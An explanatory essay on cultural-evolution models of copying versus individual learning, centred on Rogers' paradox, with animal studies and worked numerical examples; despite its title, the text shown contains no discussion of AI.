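# When copying others beats working things out alone: models from cultural evolution and what they imply for AI

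## The choice between copying others and finding out for oneself

Cultural evolution is the study of how behaviour and knowledge change as people and animals learn from one another. Researchers model populations whose members can either find things out for themselves or copy others, to see which does better when the world changes and copied knowledge becomes outdated. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) traces the field to the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman, who in the 1970s adapted the mathematics of population genetics to traits that people learn. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson extended that work in their 1985 book, *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, which includes models in which genes and culture evolve together.

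### Which foods are safe

A rat that finds an unfamiliar food can eat some and wait. If it gets sick, it avoids the food from then on; otherwise it may add the food to its diet. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) used this example to introduce the choice that the field studies, between individual learning and social learning. Individual learning, which some papers call asocial learning, is finding out by one's own trial, observation or reasoning. The rat does this by sampling the food, which takes time and energy and sometimes means swallowing poison. Social learning, or copying, here means eating what an older rat eats. The older rat is the demonstrator, the individual whose behaviour the learner copies. A rat that copies swallows less poison but never discovers a food that its elders didn't know.

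Real rats copy one another's diets by smell. A rat that smells a companion's last meal together with carbon disulfide, a compound in the companion's breath, afterwards prefers that food. Agee and Monfils (2018), in *Effect of demonstrator reliability and recency of last demonstration*, tested whether a bad experience would make rats less likely to copy. Each of 24 observer rats learned one new flavour from each of two companions and ate both flavours. After one of the two meals, 18 of the observers received an injection that made them ill. Both companions then ate further new flavours, and the observer met them together. The observers relied on the companion whose food had preceded the illness just as much as on the other one. Earlier studies that Agee and Monfils cite found that a sick companion passes on a food preference as effectively as a healthy one.

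The result illustrates one weakness of copying: the copier gets the behaviour without the evidence behind it. It does not show that rats copy blindly in general. This channel is specialised (rats acquire the preference even under anaesthesia), and in experiments on learned fear, rodents respond to who the demonstrator is.

Individual learning also misled the rats in the same experiment. The injection caused the illness and the flavoured chow was harmless, but this procedure reliably teaches rats to avoid whatever they ate before the injection. An animal's own experience can mislead it, particularly when that experience consists of a single trial.

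Copied behaviour can also persist after it stops being useful. *Fishy culture in a changing world* (Brown and Webster, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained guppies to take one of two routes to food, then gradually replaced them with untrained fish. Three days after the last trained fish was removed, the shoals still preferred the route the trained fish had used. Guppies kept to a copied route even when the other one was more efficient.

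### Copying an action or copying a goal

So far "copying" has meant doing what the demonstrator does. A learner can also copy the demonstrator's goal. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025) illustrates the difference with a fisherman who has two baits. Each bait tends to catch a different fish, and one fish is more nutritious than the other. An experienced fisherman could pass on "use this bait" or "go for this fish". A novice who uses the recommended bait is action copying, which psychologists call imitation. A novice who adopts the fish as the target and works out which bait catches it is goal copying, which psychologists call emulation.

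If each bait keeps catching the same fish, advice about which bait to use is better than advice about which fish to catch, because it leaves the novice nothing to work out. If the baits start catching different fish but the same fish is still worth catching, a novice who follows the bait advice will go after the wrong fish. Advice about the fish still holds, though each novice has to experiment with baits. If the fish themselves change in value, neither kind of advice is reliable.

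Action copying also works when neither the copier nor the person being copied understands why the action helps. Many marine species that Fijians eat contain toxins that are especially dangerous during pregnancy, and local taboos forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat these species. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) report in *The cultural niche* that the taboos reduce fish poisoning, although women who share the same taboos explain them in quite different ways. To establish the reason for herself, a woman would have to run a dangerous experiment. The copiers in Rogers' model and most other early models copy actions. Later models treated goal copying as a separate strategy.

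### Putting the choice into numbers

To compare ways of learning, a modeller has to specify how much each one benefits the learner. The payoff of a behaviour is its benefit to the individual who performs it. In evolutionary models, the payoff, which biologists call fitness, determines how many descendants or followers a learner leaves.

Rogers' model has two possible states of the environment and two behaviours, one right for each state. Everyone starts from a baseline payoff *w*. The right behaviour adds a benefit *b*, and the wrong one subtracts the same amount. An individual learner always ends up with the right behaviour, but finding it uses up a share *c* of the benefit, so that the learner earns

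*w* + *b*(1 − *c*).

In each generation, the environment resets with probability *u*, the change rate. Both states are equally likely after a reset, so half of all resets leave the state unchanged, and the probability of an actual change is *u*/2.

Now put a single copier into a population of individual learners. In the simplest version copying is free, and the copier takes over the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation, which was right at the time. With probability 1 − *u* there has been no reset and the copier collects the whole of *b*. With probability *u* there has been one, the old behaviour is as likely to be wrong as right, and the possible gain and loss cancel out. On average the lone copier earns

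*w* + *b*(1 − *u*).

A rare copier does better than the individual learners around it whenever *u*, the chance that the environment resets in a given generation, is smaller than *c*, the share of its benefit that individual learning uses up. This can happen even in an unstable environment. Rogers drew his own graph with *u* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.9. The environment then resets in four generations out of five, but a rare copier still comes out ahead because individual learning uses up nearly all of its benefit.

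### How to read an evolutionary model

A lone copier is a special case. To find out what happens when many individuals copy, modellers have to study the whole population, and *Modeling Cultural Evolution* (McElreath and Henrich, 2006) describes how they do it. They specify the population, then the life cycle (when individuals learn and when they reproduce), then the types of learner that can be inherited. From these assumptions they derive recursions, which are equations for calculating the make-up of each generation from that of the one before. Types that do better than average leave more successors, so their share of the population grows.

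An equilibrium is a population make-up that stays the same from one generation to the next. It is stable if the population moves back towards it after a small disturbance, and stable equilibria are where evolution could end up in the long run. Behaviour usually changes much faster than the mix of learner types, so modellers hold the mix fixed, let behaviour settle, and then work out which type is becoming more common.

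A practice can spread even if the people who use it don't have more children. Hybrid corn spread to nearly all Iowa farmers between 1928 and 1941 because farmers adopted it, whether or not the early adopters had larger families. It yielded about 20% more than the older varieties. McElreath and Henrich applied the standard equation for natural selection to this case, counting a year as a generation, and found that a 20% advantage would have spread the crop far too slowly. Matching the actual 13 years required an advantage of about 50%, so something the farmers did magnified the difference in payoff.

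These models deliberately leave out a great deal. McElreath and Henrich acknowledge that no real person learns only by copying, and they compare models to cartoons, which often work best with very little detail.

### When a strategy's payoff depends on how many others use it

In Rogers' model with *b* = 1, *c* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.2, an individual learner earns 0.5 above the baseline, whatever others do, and a lone copier earns 0.8. If half of the population switches to copying, the first generation of copiers still earns 0.8 each, because all their demonstrators were individual learners. In the next generation, half of the demonstrators are copiers, some of whose behaviour was already out of date, so the copiers' average drops to 0.72. It falls to 0.69 a generation later and settles at about 0.67.

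The more copiers there are, the lower the figure at which their payoff settles:

| Share of copiers (*p*) | Copier's payoff above baseline | Individual learner's payoff above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 0.50 |

This is frequency dependence, meaning that the payoff of a strategy depends on how many others use it. Boyd and colleagues explain that a copier may have copied someone who copied someone else, and so on back to someone who observed the world directly. Nobody would do so if everyone copied, and even short of that, more copiers make for longer chains, which leave more time for the world to have changed since it was observed.

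In this model, the success of a way of learning depends on how many others use it, but the success of a behaviour does not. A safe food is safe however many rats eat it. Rogers points out that the success of social behaviour ordinarily depends on what other people are doing (for example, which side of the road they drive on), and he thinks the model is probably a poor guide there.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

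People who ask whether copying is a good idea may mean any of three questions, and the answers can differ even for the same set of numbers.

Whether a single learner benefits from copying depends on how many others copy. With the numbers above, a newcomer does better by copying if fewer than three-quarters of the population are copiers, and by finding out for itself if more are. Being right more often also doesn't necessarily mean being better off. McElreath and Henrich warn that someone who samples only behaviour will see individual learners getting it right more often and may overrate them, because what they gave up to learn isn't visible.

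Copying spreads as long as copiers get higher payoffs than individual learners. Boyd and colleagues stress that the average payoff of the population plays no part. They liken copying to cheating on a test, where the cheat skips studying but gets the same mark as the student in the next seat. In the example, copying spreads from almost nothing to 75% and stops there, because beyond that point copiers do worse than individual learners.

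When 75% of the population are copiers, everyone earns 0.5, the same as before anyone copied. Copying therefore hasn't raised the population's average payoff, a result biologists call Rogers' paradox.

Even serious authors have confused these questions. Boyd and colleagues quote a group of evolutionary psychologists who argued that copying spreads the effort of a discovery over many learners, so that knowledge accumulates. Copying probably does save effort in most cases, but if that is its only advantage, copiers multiply until the advantage is gone and the population adapts no better than before. The opposite mistake would be to infer from the paradox that human culture is useless. Rogers assumed most people would agree that human culture is adaptive, and concluded that his model must leave out the reason.

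### What each kind of evidence can establish

The argument so far rests mostly on a mathematical model, which is well suited to establishing whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014), in *Not Just a Theory*, regard this as a test in its own right, since a verbal argument that fails it is wrong. Only empirical work can establish whether nature meets the assumptions. Rogers, for example, invented a species, the "snerdwump", to examine the claim that a capacity for culture produced by natural selection must be adaptive. One consistent counterexample, even an imaginary one, is enough to refute a claim that general, but it doesn't show how closely people resemble snerdwumps.

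Simulations follow each learner separately, so researchers can include details that would make a model too hard to solve with algebra. In *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning*, Turner, Moya and colleagues (2023) object to the common assumption that individual learners can accept a penalty and learn the best behaviour for certain. All the agents in their simulation learn by trial and error from unreliable rewards, and copiers differ only in starting life with preferences taken from someone in the previous generation. Frequent change in the environment reduced copying, as simpler models predict. A larger number of options favoured copying, even when the environment changed often. Such results cover only the settings the researchers ran, and it can be hard to tell which assumption is responsible for them.

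In experiments, researchers can observe behaviour that modellers have to guess. Derex and colleagues emphasise that experimenters can also assign participants to conditions at random and change one thing at a time, which historical and observational methods seldom allow. But the experimental situation is artificial. A laboratory rat choosing between two bowls of flavoured chow faces a much simpler problem than a rat in a sewer.

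Field observation is realistic, but it makes copying hard to isolate, because animals that live in the same place may behave alike simply because they share an environment. Researchers can sometimes intervene to separate the two explanations. Brown and Webster describe a study of French grunts, reef fish in the Virgin Islands that travel along fixed routes between their resting places and feeding grounds. Fish that researchers moved into an established group took up the local route. When the researchers first removed all the residents, the transplanted fish kept to headings like those they would have used at home.

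Orangutans learn to eat about 250 different foods, most of them before they leave their mothers. In *Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials*, Howard-Spink, Tennie and colleagues (2025) examined whether the young need to copy others to do this. They had 22,547 hours of observations from Sumatra, collected over 12 years, but could not tell from these alone, because a young orangutan comes across food thousands of times as it grows up and might eventually have tried everything by itself. So they used the field data to set every parameter of a simulation, then removed different forms of social learning from the simulated young. Diets reliably reached adult-like breadth only when the young could learn from others in several ways, such as watching another animal feed at close range. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the simulation estimates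 what young orangutans would explore without close company. It bases that estimate on how wild ones explore when others are further off, and an orangutan that had never had company might explore more.

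## Rogers' model: why cheap copying need not raise average payoffs

Rogers built his model to settle an argument over sociobiology, the attempt to explain social behaviour, including that of humans, by natural selection. Sociobiology divided social scientists in the 1970s and 1980s. Critics held that biology constrains culture too weakly for models of genetic evolution to be much use in understanding why people behave differently from one another. Sociobiologists answered with what Boyd and Richerson called the "argument from natural origins": if behaviour learned from others tended to reduce fitness, natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity to learn it. They concluded that behaviour should enhance fitness however people acquire it, and that researchers can therefore ignore how culture passes it on.

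Both camps offered their premises as general truths about culture or evolution, so Rogers could test them on his imaginary snerdwumps. He also separated adaptation from natural selection, two ideas that evolutionists often merged. He used "adaptation" only for the observation that organisms suit their environments. Natural selection can explain adaptation when it raises a population's average fitness, but it doesn't always do so. By this standard, a capacity for culture is adaptive only if a population that has it is fitter, on average, than one without it.

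### How old is a copier's information?

An individual learner's payoff is *b*(1 − *c*) above the baseline, whatever everyone else does. A copier's payoff depends on how long ago someone last learned the behaviour directly from the environment. To calculate the copier's payoff, Rogers held the share of copiers, *p*, fixed while behaviour settled down.

A copier takes its behaviour from a random member of the previous generation. With probability 1 − *p* that demonstrator is an individual learner, and the information is one generation old. With probability *p* the demonstrator is another copier, who took the behaviour from the generation before. The chance that the chain reaches an individual learner exactly *t* generations back is

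*p*ᵗ⁻¹(1 − *p*).

The behaviour was right when that individual learner found it. The chance that the environment has not reset in the *t* generations since is (1 − *u*)ᵗ. If it has reset even once, the copier gains nothing on average.

Multiplying the two probabilities and adding up over every possible age gives the copier's expected payoff above the baseline:

*b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) × [1 + *p*(1 − *u*) + *p*²(1 − *u*)² + …].

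Each term in the bracket is *p*(1 − *u*) times the one before it, so this is a geometric series, and it sums to 1/(1 − *p*(1 − *u*)). The copier therefore earns

*b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

When copiers are very rare, a copier's average payoff is *b*(1 − *u*). When everyone copies, it is zero, because nobody has looked at the environment and the behaviour they copy is no better than a guess.

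Copying stops spreading when copiers and individual learners earn the same. Setting the expression above equal to *b*(1 − *c*) and solving for *p* gives the equilibrium share of copiers:

*p*\* = (*c* − *u*) / (*c*(1 − *u*)).

This is above zero only if *u* is smaller than *c*, which is also the condition for a lone copier to gain.

### A worked example

Suppose that the benefit *b* is 1, individual learning uses up 40% of it (*c* = 0.4), and the environment resets in one generation out of ten (*u* = 0.1). Individual learners then get 0.6 above the baseline, and copiers get 0.9 while they are rare.

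If half the population copies, half of the copiers have information that is one generation old, a quarter have information two generations old, an eighth three generations old, and so on. The chances that information of these ages is still good are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Averaged over all copiers, the chance is about 0.82.

| Share of copiers (*p*) | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Population average |
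|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 83% (equilibrium) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

At equilibrium, a copier's information is six generations old on average, and copiers behave correctly 80% of the time. Everyone's payoff is 0.6, the same as in a population without copying.

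The last column shows that copying raises the average at first, to a peak of about 0.71 when roughly 55% of the population copies. At that point a copier still gets 0.80 and an individual learner 0.6, so selection keeps increasing the share of copiers. Each additional copier makes the other copiers' information a little older, and the gain in the average eventually disappears.

Improving copying doesn't raise the average payoff either. In the example, copying uses up none of the benefit, but Rogers also allowed for it to use up some. If it uses up 10%, the equilibrium share of copiers falls from 83% to 78%, and everyone still earns 0.6. Any improvement in copying therefore only increases the share of copiers. The average payoff at equilibrium is *b*(1 − *c*), so in this model it rises only if individual learning uses up less of the benefit or the benefit itself is larger.

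Rogers first made the argument with a graph. The individual learners' payoff is a flat line, and the copiers' payoff starts above it and falls below it as copying spreads. Any steadily falling curve gives the same result, whatever its exact formula, because the population settles where the curve crosses the flat line.

The equality holds only as a long-run average, and single generations can be well off it. *Model 18*, part of Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, simulates 10,000 agents in a version of the model where individual learners find the right behaviour only half the time and the environment changes in about one generation in ten. Copiers made up around 80% of the population. The average payoff fluctuated around the level of the individual learners, dropping after each environmental change and recovering as copiers picked up the new behaviour. When Mesoudi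 switched off environmental change, the paradox disappeared because copied behaviour never went out of date. Copiers took over almost completely, and the average payoff rose clearly above that of individual learners.

### What the result did to the dispute

The model counts against the claim that a capacity produced by natural selection must be adaptive. But sociobiologists could retreat to a weaker position, that culture leaves people behaving roughly as a purely genetic model would predict. To test this, Rogers calculated the correlation between behaviour and environment. A value of 1 means that everyone behaves correctly, and 0 means that behaviour has nothing to do with the state of the world. With free copying, wherever copying can spread, the correlation at equilibrium is

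(1 − *c*) / (1 − *u*).

In the worked example the correlation is 0.67, which corresponds to 83% of the population behaving correctly. The correlation is always positive, so natural selection constrains culture in this species. But if individual learning reduces fitness enough, the correlation can be so small that the constraint hardly matters. Rogers concluded that neither side could win the argument by appealing to general properties of culture or evolution.

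Oddly, the formula implies that behaviour fits the environment better when the environment changes more often. If *u* rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in the example, the share of the population behaving correctly rises from 83% to 93%, because the share of copiers falls to 36%. Rogers thought this might explain why a genetic model had worked well for the food choices of the Aché, foragers in eastern Paraguay. The availability of different foods may change too quickly for tradition to be a good guide, so people have to find out for themselves. He expected genetic models to do badly for hunting techniques, which are hard to discover alone and stay useful for a long time.

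He asked readers to be somewhat sceptical of these applications because they require a realistic model, whereas the refutation requires only a consistent one. He also calculated how slowly the world would have to change for a population to copy a great deal and still behave well. With 90% copiers and a correlation of 0.9, changes would have to average 162 generations apart, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

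### Longer lives

Everyone in Rogers' model learns, reproduces and dies on the same schedule. In real populations the old and the young live side by side, and a learner may learn something useful from those who have survived. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, rebuilt the model with overlapping generations. Juveniles learn once, either by copying an adult or on their own, and then live on as adults who reproduce but no longer learn.

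Rogers' paradox held in Deffner and McElreath's age-structured model, where a population with copiers grew no faster than one made up only of individual learners. They explain that copying raises average fitness only if it makes individual learning more accurate or reduces the fitness lost in doing it, and age structure does neither. They add that the result isn't inherently paradoxical, only contrary to many researchers' intuitions.

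Age did change who was worth copying. If the right behaviour helps an animal survive, older animals are more likely to have it, because many of those without it have died. In one set of simulations, where individual learning succeeded only half the time, copiers reached 98% of the population when the right behaviour improved survival, and 38% when it improved only fertility. When it improved survival, the population eventually became almost fully adapted during long stable periods, which individual learners alone could not achieve. But it also took longer to recover when the environment changed, because so few of its members were learning individually. A population can therefore have more well-adapted members without being fitter on average.

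### Learners that evolve as fast as behaviour

Rogers assumed that genes change much more slowly than culture, which allowed him to hold *p* fixed. Franz and Nunn (2009) dropped this assumption in *Rapid evolution of social learning*. They simulated the mix of learners and the spread of behaviour together, generation by generation, in an environment that never returns to an earlier state. Each run lasted 200,000 generations.

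Copying raised the average payoff in many of their runs. Just after the environment changes, copiers do badly and individual learners multiply. As the right behaviour becomes common again, copiers regain the advantage. Individuals therefore learn for themselves, and take the payoff penalty for doing so, mostly when copying works badly. The gain was largest when changes were rare, the penalty for individual learning was moderate and the right behaviour had a large payoff.

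The largest gain put average fitness 120% above that of individual learners, but this was in runs where the right behaviour added ten times the baseline fitness, so an animal with it left eleven times as many offspring as one without. When the benefit was a tenth of the baseline, the gain was at most a few tenths of a percent. Franz and Nunn accept that Rogers' result remains a good approximation when benefits are small, when the environment changes often, or when individual learning lowers fitness either very little or a great deal. They consider slow environmental change the more realistic case for most animals, including early humans.

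Franz and Nunn's conclusion also depends on their use of the ordinary average across generations. Population growth multiplies, so a population that doubles in one generation and halves in the next ends up where it started, even though its ordinary average growth factor is 1.25. The geometric average, which multiplies the growth factors instead of adding them, is 1. Aoki and Feldman use the geometric average in *Evolution of learning strategies in temporally and spatially variable environments* (2014), and they find the paradox every time in a very similar model.

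Individual learners always have the same fitness, so their share of the population shrinks in generations when average fitness is above that level and grows when it is below. If their share keeps returning to where it was, the geometric mean of the population's average fitness across generations must equal their own fitness. The same logic applies to Franz and Nunn's simulation, apart from a small mutation rate that kept rare types from vanishing. At least part of the gain they report therefore comes from taking an arithmetic mean across generations, and that part would not make the population grow faster in the long run.

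### Different ways for the world to change

Aoki and Feldman reviewed 11 models of how learning evolves. The paradox always occurred in two of them, including their version of Rogers' model. It occurred for only some parameter values in four others, and it did not occur in another two. They did not determine whether it occurs in the other three.

Much of the disagreement comes from how modellers represent environmental change, as a single set of numbers can show. In Aoki and Feldman's versions, payoffs are chances of survival. Suppose that 30% of individual learners die while learning, the wrong behaviour kills 40% of those who have it, and the environment changes in one generation out of ten.

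- With Rogers' method, in a world that never returns to an earlier state, the population settles at 96% copiers and 70% survive, the same as among individual learners alone.
- If the modeller tracks learners and behaviour together and a new environment arrives every tenth generation, individual learners and copiers again coexist, and survival (as a geometric average) is again 70%.
- If a tenth of all correct behaviour goes out of date in every generation, instead of all of it at once every ten generations, copiers take over completely and 90% survive.

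The steady loss of a tenth per generation is a common mathematical shortcut. It removes the need for individual learners because some correct behaviour is always left to copy, and animals with the wrong behaviour are more likely to die before anyone copies them. Aoki and Feldman point to a model by Kendal and colleagues that is the same except that correct behaviour increases fertility instead of survival. In that model, copiers never take over and the paradox remains.

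They make two criticisms of Rogers' derivation. The first is that the paradox is "inherent" in it, because he finds the equilibrium by setting the payoffs of copiers and individual learners equal, and the payoff of individual learners is fixed. This is true, but any stable mixture of pure copiers and pure individual learners needs equal payoffs over the long run, so the paradox depends on whether the population ends up as such a mixture. The second is that Rogers missed a possible outcome. If the environment alternates between two states, a population of only copiers can be stable and do better than individual learners. With the numbers above, its average survival would be about 77%.

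A population of copiers can be stable only if individual learning does worse than guessing. In this example, someone who picked one of the two behaviours at random would survive 80% of the time, compared with 70% for an individual learner. Rogers' payoffs rule out learning that bad, since his individual learners always keep some of the benefit. The criticism shows that his method can miss things, but it doesn't overturn his result for the cases he studied.

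Models in which each individual can both copy and learn alone pose a more serious challenge. In one that Aoki and Feldman examined, natural selection adjusts the probability that an individual learns alone instead of copying. The average payoff rose above that of pure individual learners but did not reach the highest possible level. They could not explain why the paradox disappears in this model but persists in the matching model with separate types.

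These models agree much more on when copying spreads. In *Individual Versus Social Learning*, Feldman, Aoki and Kumm (1996) found that more frequent change made it harder for copying to evolve in every model they studied. The relationship is less simple when learners choose carefully whom to copy, or copy first and learn individually later. How often the world changes predicts fairly well whether copying from random demonstrators will spread, but is a poor guide to whether copying will make the population better off.

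### Copying people like oneself

Copied behaviour can also be wrong because the demonstrator lives under different conditions. A recent migrant deciding which car to buy or which loan to take may do well to copy other migrants, whose visa status and access to credit are similar. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* (Pérez Velilla and Smaldino, 2026) models this kind of choice. Its population consists of groups with visible markers, and different behaviours are right for different groups. Learners can favour demonstrators from their own group or from outside it, with a payoff penalty that grows with the strength of the preference.

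In this model, copying can become more valuable as it spreads. When the markers are informative, each round of copying steers learners towards better-informed demonstrators, so the stock of knowledge improves, up to a ceiling. Copying may therefore have to be common already before it can spread further. For example, if copying at random is worse than individual learning by three times what a learner gains from choosing demonstrators well, copying dies out when it starts at less than half of all learning. Above half, it takes over and average payoffs rise.

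Rogers' paradox returns once the cost of copying rises with the number of people who copy. Pérez Velilla and Smaldino suggest several reasons why it might, such as copiers using up the same resource. Copying can then stop spreading before everyone copies, at the point where copiers earn no more than individual learners. As in Rogers' model, more people are copying at that point than would be best for the population.

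This is only limited support for Rogers. The right behaviour for each group never changes in this model, so information can't go out of date. The payoff to copying falls because Pérez Velilla and Smaldino added a cost that lowers it. One of their justifications for the cost is that copiers crowd out the individual learners who track environmental change, which is Rogers' own mechanism. The model does confirm that the paradox doesn't require outdated information, only something that lowers the payoff of copying to the fixed payoff of individual learning.

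### What two behaviours leave out

In Rogers' model, an individual learner always finds the best available behaviour within one lifetime. Copying can save the effort of finding it, but can't give anyone a better behaviour than they could have found alone. We therefore can't use the model to test whether copying lets a population build on earlier discoveries. Rogers wrote that the value of culturally transmitted information in his model "does not accumulate; it decays".

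Having only two behaviours also makes outdated information more useful in the model than it often is in reality. After a reset, the old behaviour is still right half the time, whereas with a hundred possible behaviours it would almost always be wrong. But more options also make individual learning harder, and in simulations by Turner and colleagues this effect was strong enough to favour copying. A model with two options can't be used to compare these effects. It also can't represent goal copying, because it includes nothing between a behaviour and its payoff that a learner could adopt as a goal.

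*Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* (2024) treats Rogers' paradox as an example of the limits of oversimplified agent models. It links the failure of copying to cascades in which imitation amplifies one individual's error, as when a nervous wildebeest sets off a stampede. Such cascades happen, but Rogers' model can't be evidence about them, because his individual learners make no mistakes and his copiers reproduce behaviour exactly. The copiers lose out only because their information is old.

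Rogers named four omissions from his model that might explain why human culture is adaptive after all. In the model, successful individuals are no more likely than others to be copied, copiers do not prefer better behaviours, and nobody improves on what they have copied. Individuals also ignore the quality of the available information when deciding how to learn, whereas a critical learner would copy first and learn individually only if the copied behaviour proved unsatisfactory. Rogers could not tell how much each omission mattered.

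## Models in which copying does raise average payoffs

Boyd and Richerson took up Rogers' question in a 1995 paper, *Why does culture increase human adaptability?* They agreed that his conclusion follows if the only advantage of copying is that copiers avoid the reduction in payoff from learning individually. Ladas, Kavadias and Hutchison-Krupat (2023), in *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources*, note that the result still held when Boyd and Richerson changed how the environment varies and when they let copiers identify which demonstrators were individual learners.

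The average payoff in Rogers' model settles at whatever individual learners earn, so copying can raise it only by making individual learning easier or more accurate. Boyd and Richerson described two ways this can happen.

### Learning alone only when it is easy

Individual learning is harder on some occasions than others. Boyd and colleagues give the example of an Inuit hunter who happens to see how the colour and texture of ice relate to its stability on windy days just after a thaw. Most hunters never make that observation and would struggle to work out the connection. An animal that can't copy has to use whatever evidence it gets, but one that can copy is able to learn alone when the evidence is clear and follow others when it isn't.

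Suppose that in Rogers' setting, with *b* = 1 and *u* = 0.1, half of all learners come across a clear clue in each generation. Learning alone reduces their payoff by 0.1, to 0.9, and everyone else's by 0.7, to 0.3. If everyone learns alone, the average payoff is 0.6. If only those with a clear clue learn alone, the other half copy and earn 0.82, as copiers do in Rogers' model when they make up half the population, and the average rises to 0.86. Nobody gains by switching, because those with a clear clue would drop from 0.9 to 0.82 by copying, and those without one from 0.82 to 0.3 by learning alone.

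In the models that Boyd and colleagues describe, learners inherit a threshold for how good their evidence must be before they act on it instead of copying others. As the threshold rises, individual learning becomes more accurate or takes less effort, but more people copy and the population responds more slowly to change. The population evolves toward a mixture of individual learning and copying, with a higher average payoff than a population without copying. If good evidence is rare and the environment is fairly stable, most people end up copying even when their own weak evidence favors a different behavior.

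Boyd and Richerson's other way for copying to raise average payoffs is for people to improve what they copy. Someone who copies a reasonably good bow can spend their effort adjusting it, which is easier than designing one from nothing. When a design is not yet the best possible, about half of all very small random changes improve it, whereas most large changes make it worse. Improvements would be lost when their maker died if nobody copied them, but copying lets the next generation start from the improved bow, so the same effort at individual learning achieves more. How far improvements accumulate depends on how accurately people copy.

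### Copying first and checking the result

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) adds critical learners to Rogers' model. These learners copy first and learn alone only if copying fails. The paper also allows individual learning to fail and copying to be inaccurate.

In this model, critical learning always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. Once common, it also resists invasion by the other strategies unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or the act of copying reduces fitness much more than individual learning does. The success rate of individual learning has little effect on these results.

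The gain is easy to calculate in Rogers' setting with *b* = 1, *c* = 0.4 and *u* = 0.1. Suppose that everyone copies, finds out for free whether the copied behaviour works, and learns individually if it doesn't. Everyone in the previous generation ended up with the right behaviour, so a copied behaviour is wrong only if the environment has actually changed since, which has a probability of *u*/2 = 0.05. The average payoff is therefore

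1 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.98.

A population of individual learners earns an average payoff of 0.6, and so does Rogers' mixture of individual learners and copiers. The check raises the population's average payoff by up to 0.38.

Testing one behaviour has to take much less effort than finding the right one. This is more plausible with many possible behaviours than with only two, where discovering that one is wrong reveals that the other is right. An angler can easily see that a bait is catching nothing without knowing which of fifty others would work. If there are so many possible behaviours that an outdated one never becomes right again, copied behaviour fails in 10% of generations instead of 5%, and the average payoff is 0.96.

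Critical learning can also make a population right more often than any individual would be alone. In *Model 18*, individual learning lowers the payoff by 0.2 and succeeds half the time. The right behaviour adds 1 and the wrong one adds nothing. After the environment changes, all the copied behaviour is wrong, so everyone tries individually and half succeed. In the next generation, half copy a behaviour that works. The rest try for themselves and half of them succeed, so 75% are right. A generation later, 88% are. If the environment changes every ten generations on average, about 91% are right in the long run, and the average payoff is about 0.87, compared with 0.30 for individual learners. Critical learners also do better as they become more common, because they leave more correct behaviour for others to copy.

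### When the check is costly or unreliable

If checking reduces a learner's payoff, critical learners face the same problem as Rogers' individual learners, because others can copy them without doing the work. In a population where everyone else checks, a rare copier who doesn't check earns 0.90, while those who check earn 0.98 minus the reduction. If the reduction is more than 0.08, copiers who don't check earn more and begin to spread.

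As they spread, more outdated behaviour circulates and checking becomes more valuable. The two types can coexist, with these results:

| Cost of the check | Average if everyone checked | Share who copy without checking at equilibrium | Average at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 0% | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.88 |
| 0.20 | 0.78 | 67% | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 81% | 0.63 |
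| 0.35 | 0.63 | 83% | 0.60 |

When checking lowers a learner's payoff by 0.32 or more, critical learners can't become established in Rogers' mixture of copiers and individual learners, and the average payoff goes back to 0.6. When the reduction is between 0.32 and 0.38, everyone would be better off if they all checked, but selection doesn't maintain checking.

A free check can miss many failures and still raise the average payoff, because a mistake that gets past one generation may be caught in the next. If the check detects half of all failures, a population of critical learners averages 0.89. If it detects one in five, the average is 0.70. If it detected only one in ten, the average would be 0.52, less than the 0.6 that individual learners earn. Individual learners would then persist alongside the critical learners, and everyone would earn 0.6, as in Rogers' result.

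False alarms don't leave anyone with the wrong behaviour, but each one lowers the learner's payoff by 0.4 through unnecessary individual learning. A learner whose check rejected everything would always learn individually.

The ability to copy may also lower payoffs by a fixed amount, for example because it requires brain tissue. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, modelled learners who acquire a skill from a skilled demonstrator if they meet one and otherwise try to learn it alone. Suppose someone learning alone succeeds one time in ten, the environment changes once in a hundred generations, and both ways of learning lower payoffs equally. If each learner observes one demonstrator, the ability to copy can spread when rare only if having it lowers payoffs by less than 9% of the benefit of the skill. Once everyone has the ability, it persists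 as long as this reduction is no more than 82% of the benefit.

The gap arises because the first copiers have almost no skilled people to copy, whereas in a population of copiers the skill builds up over generations. For costs between 9% and 82%, copying would make the population better off, but it can't spread while copiers are rare.

### Trying alone first

A conditional learner tries individual learning first and copies only if that fails, which is the reverse of a critical learner's order. In Rogers' setting individual learning never fails, so a conditional learner would never copy and would earn 0.6. Comparing the two strategies is interesting only when individual learning is unreliable.

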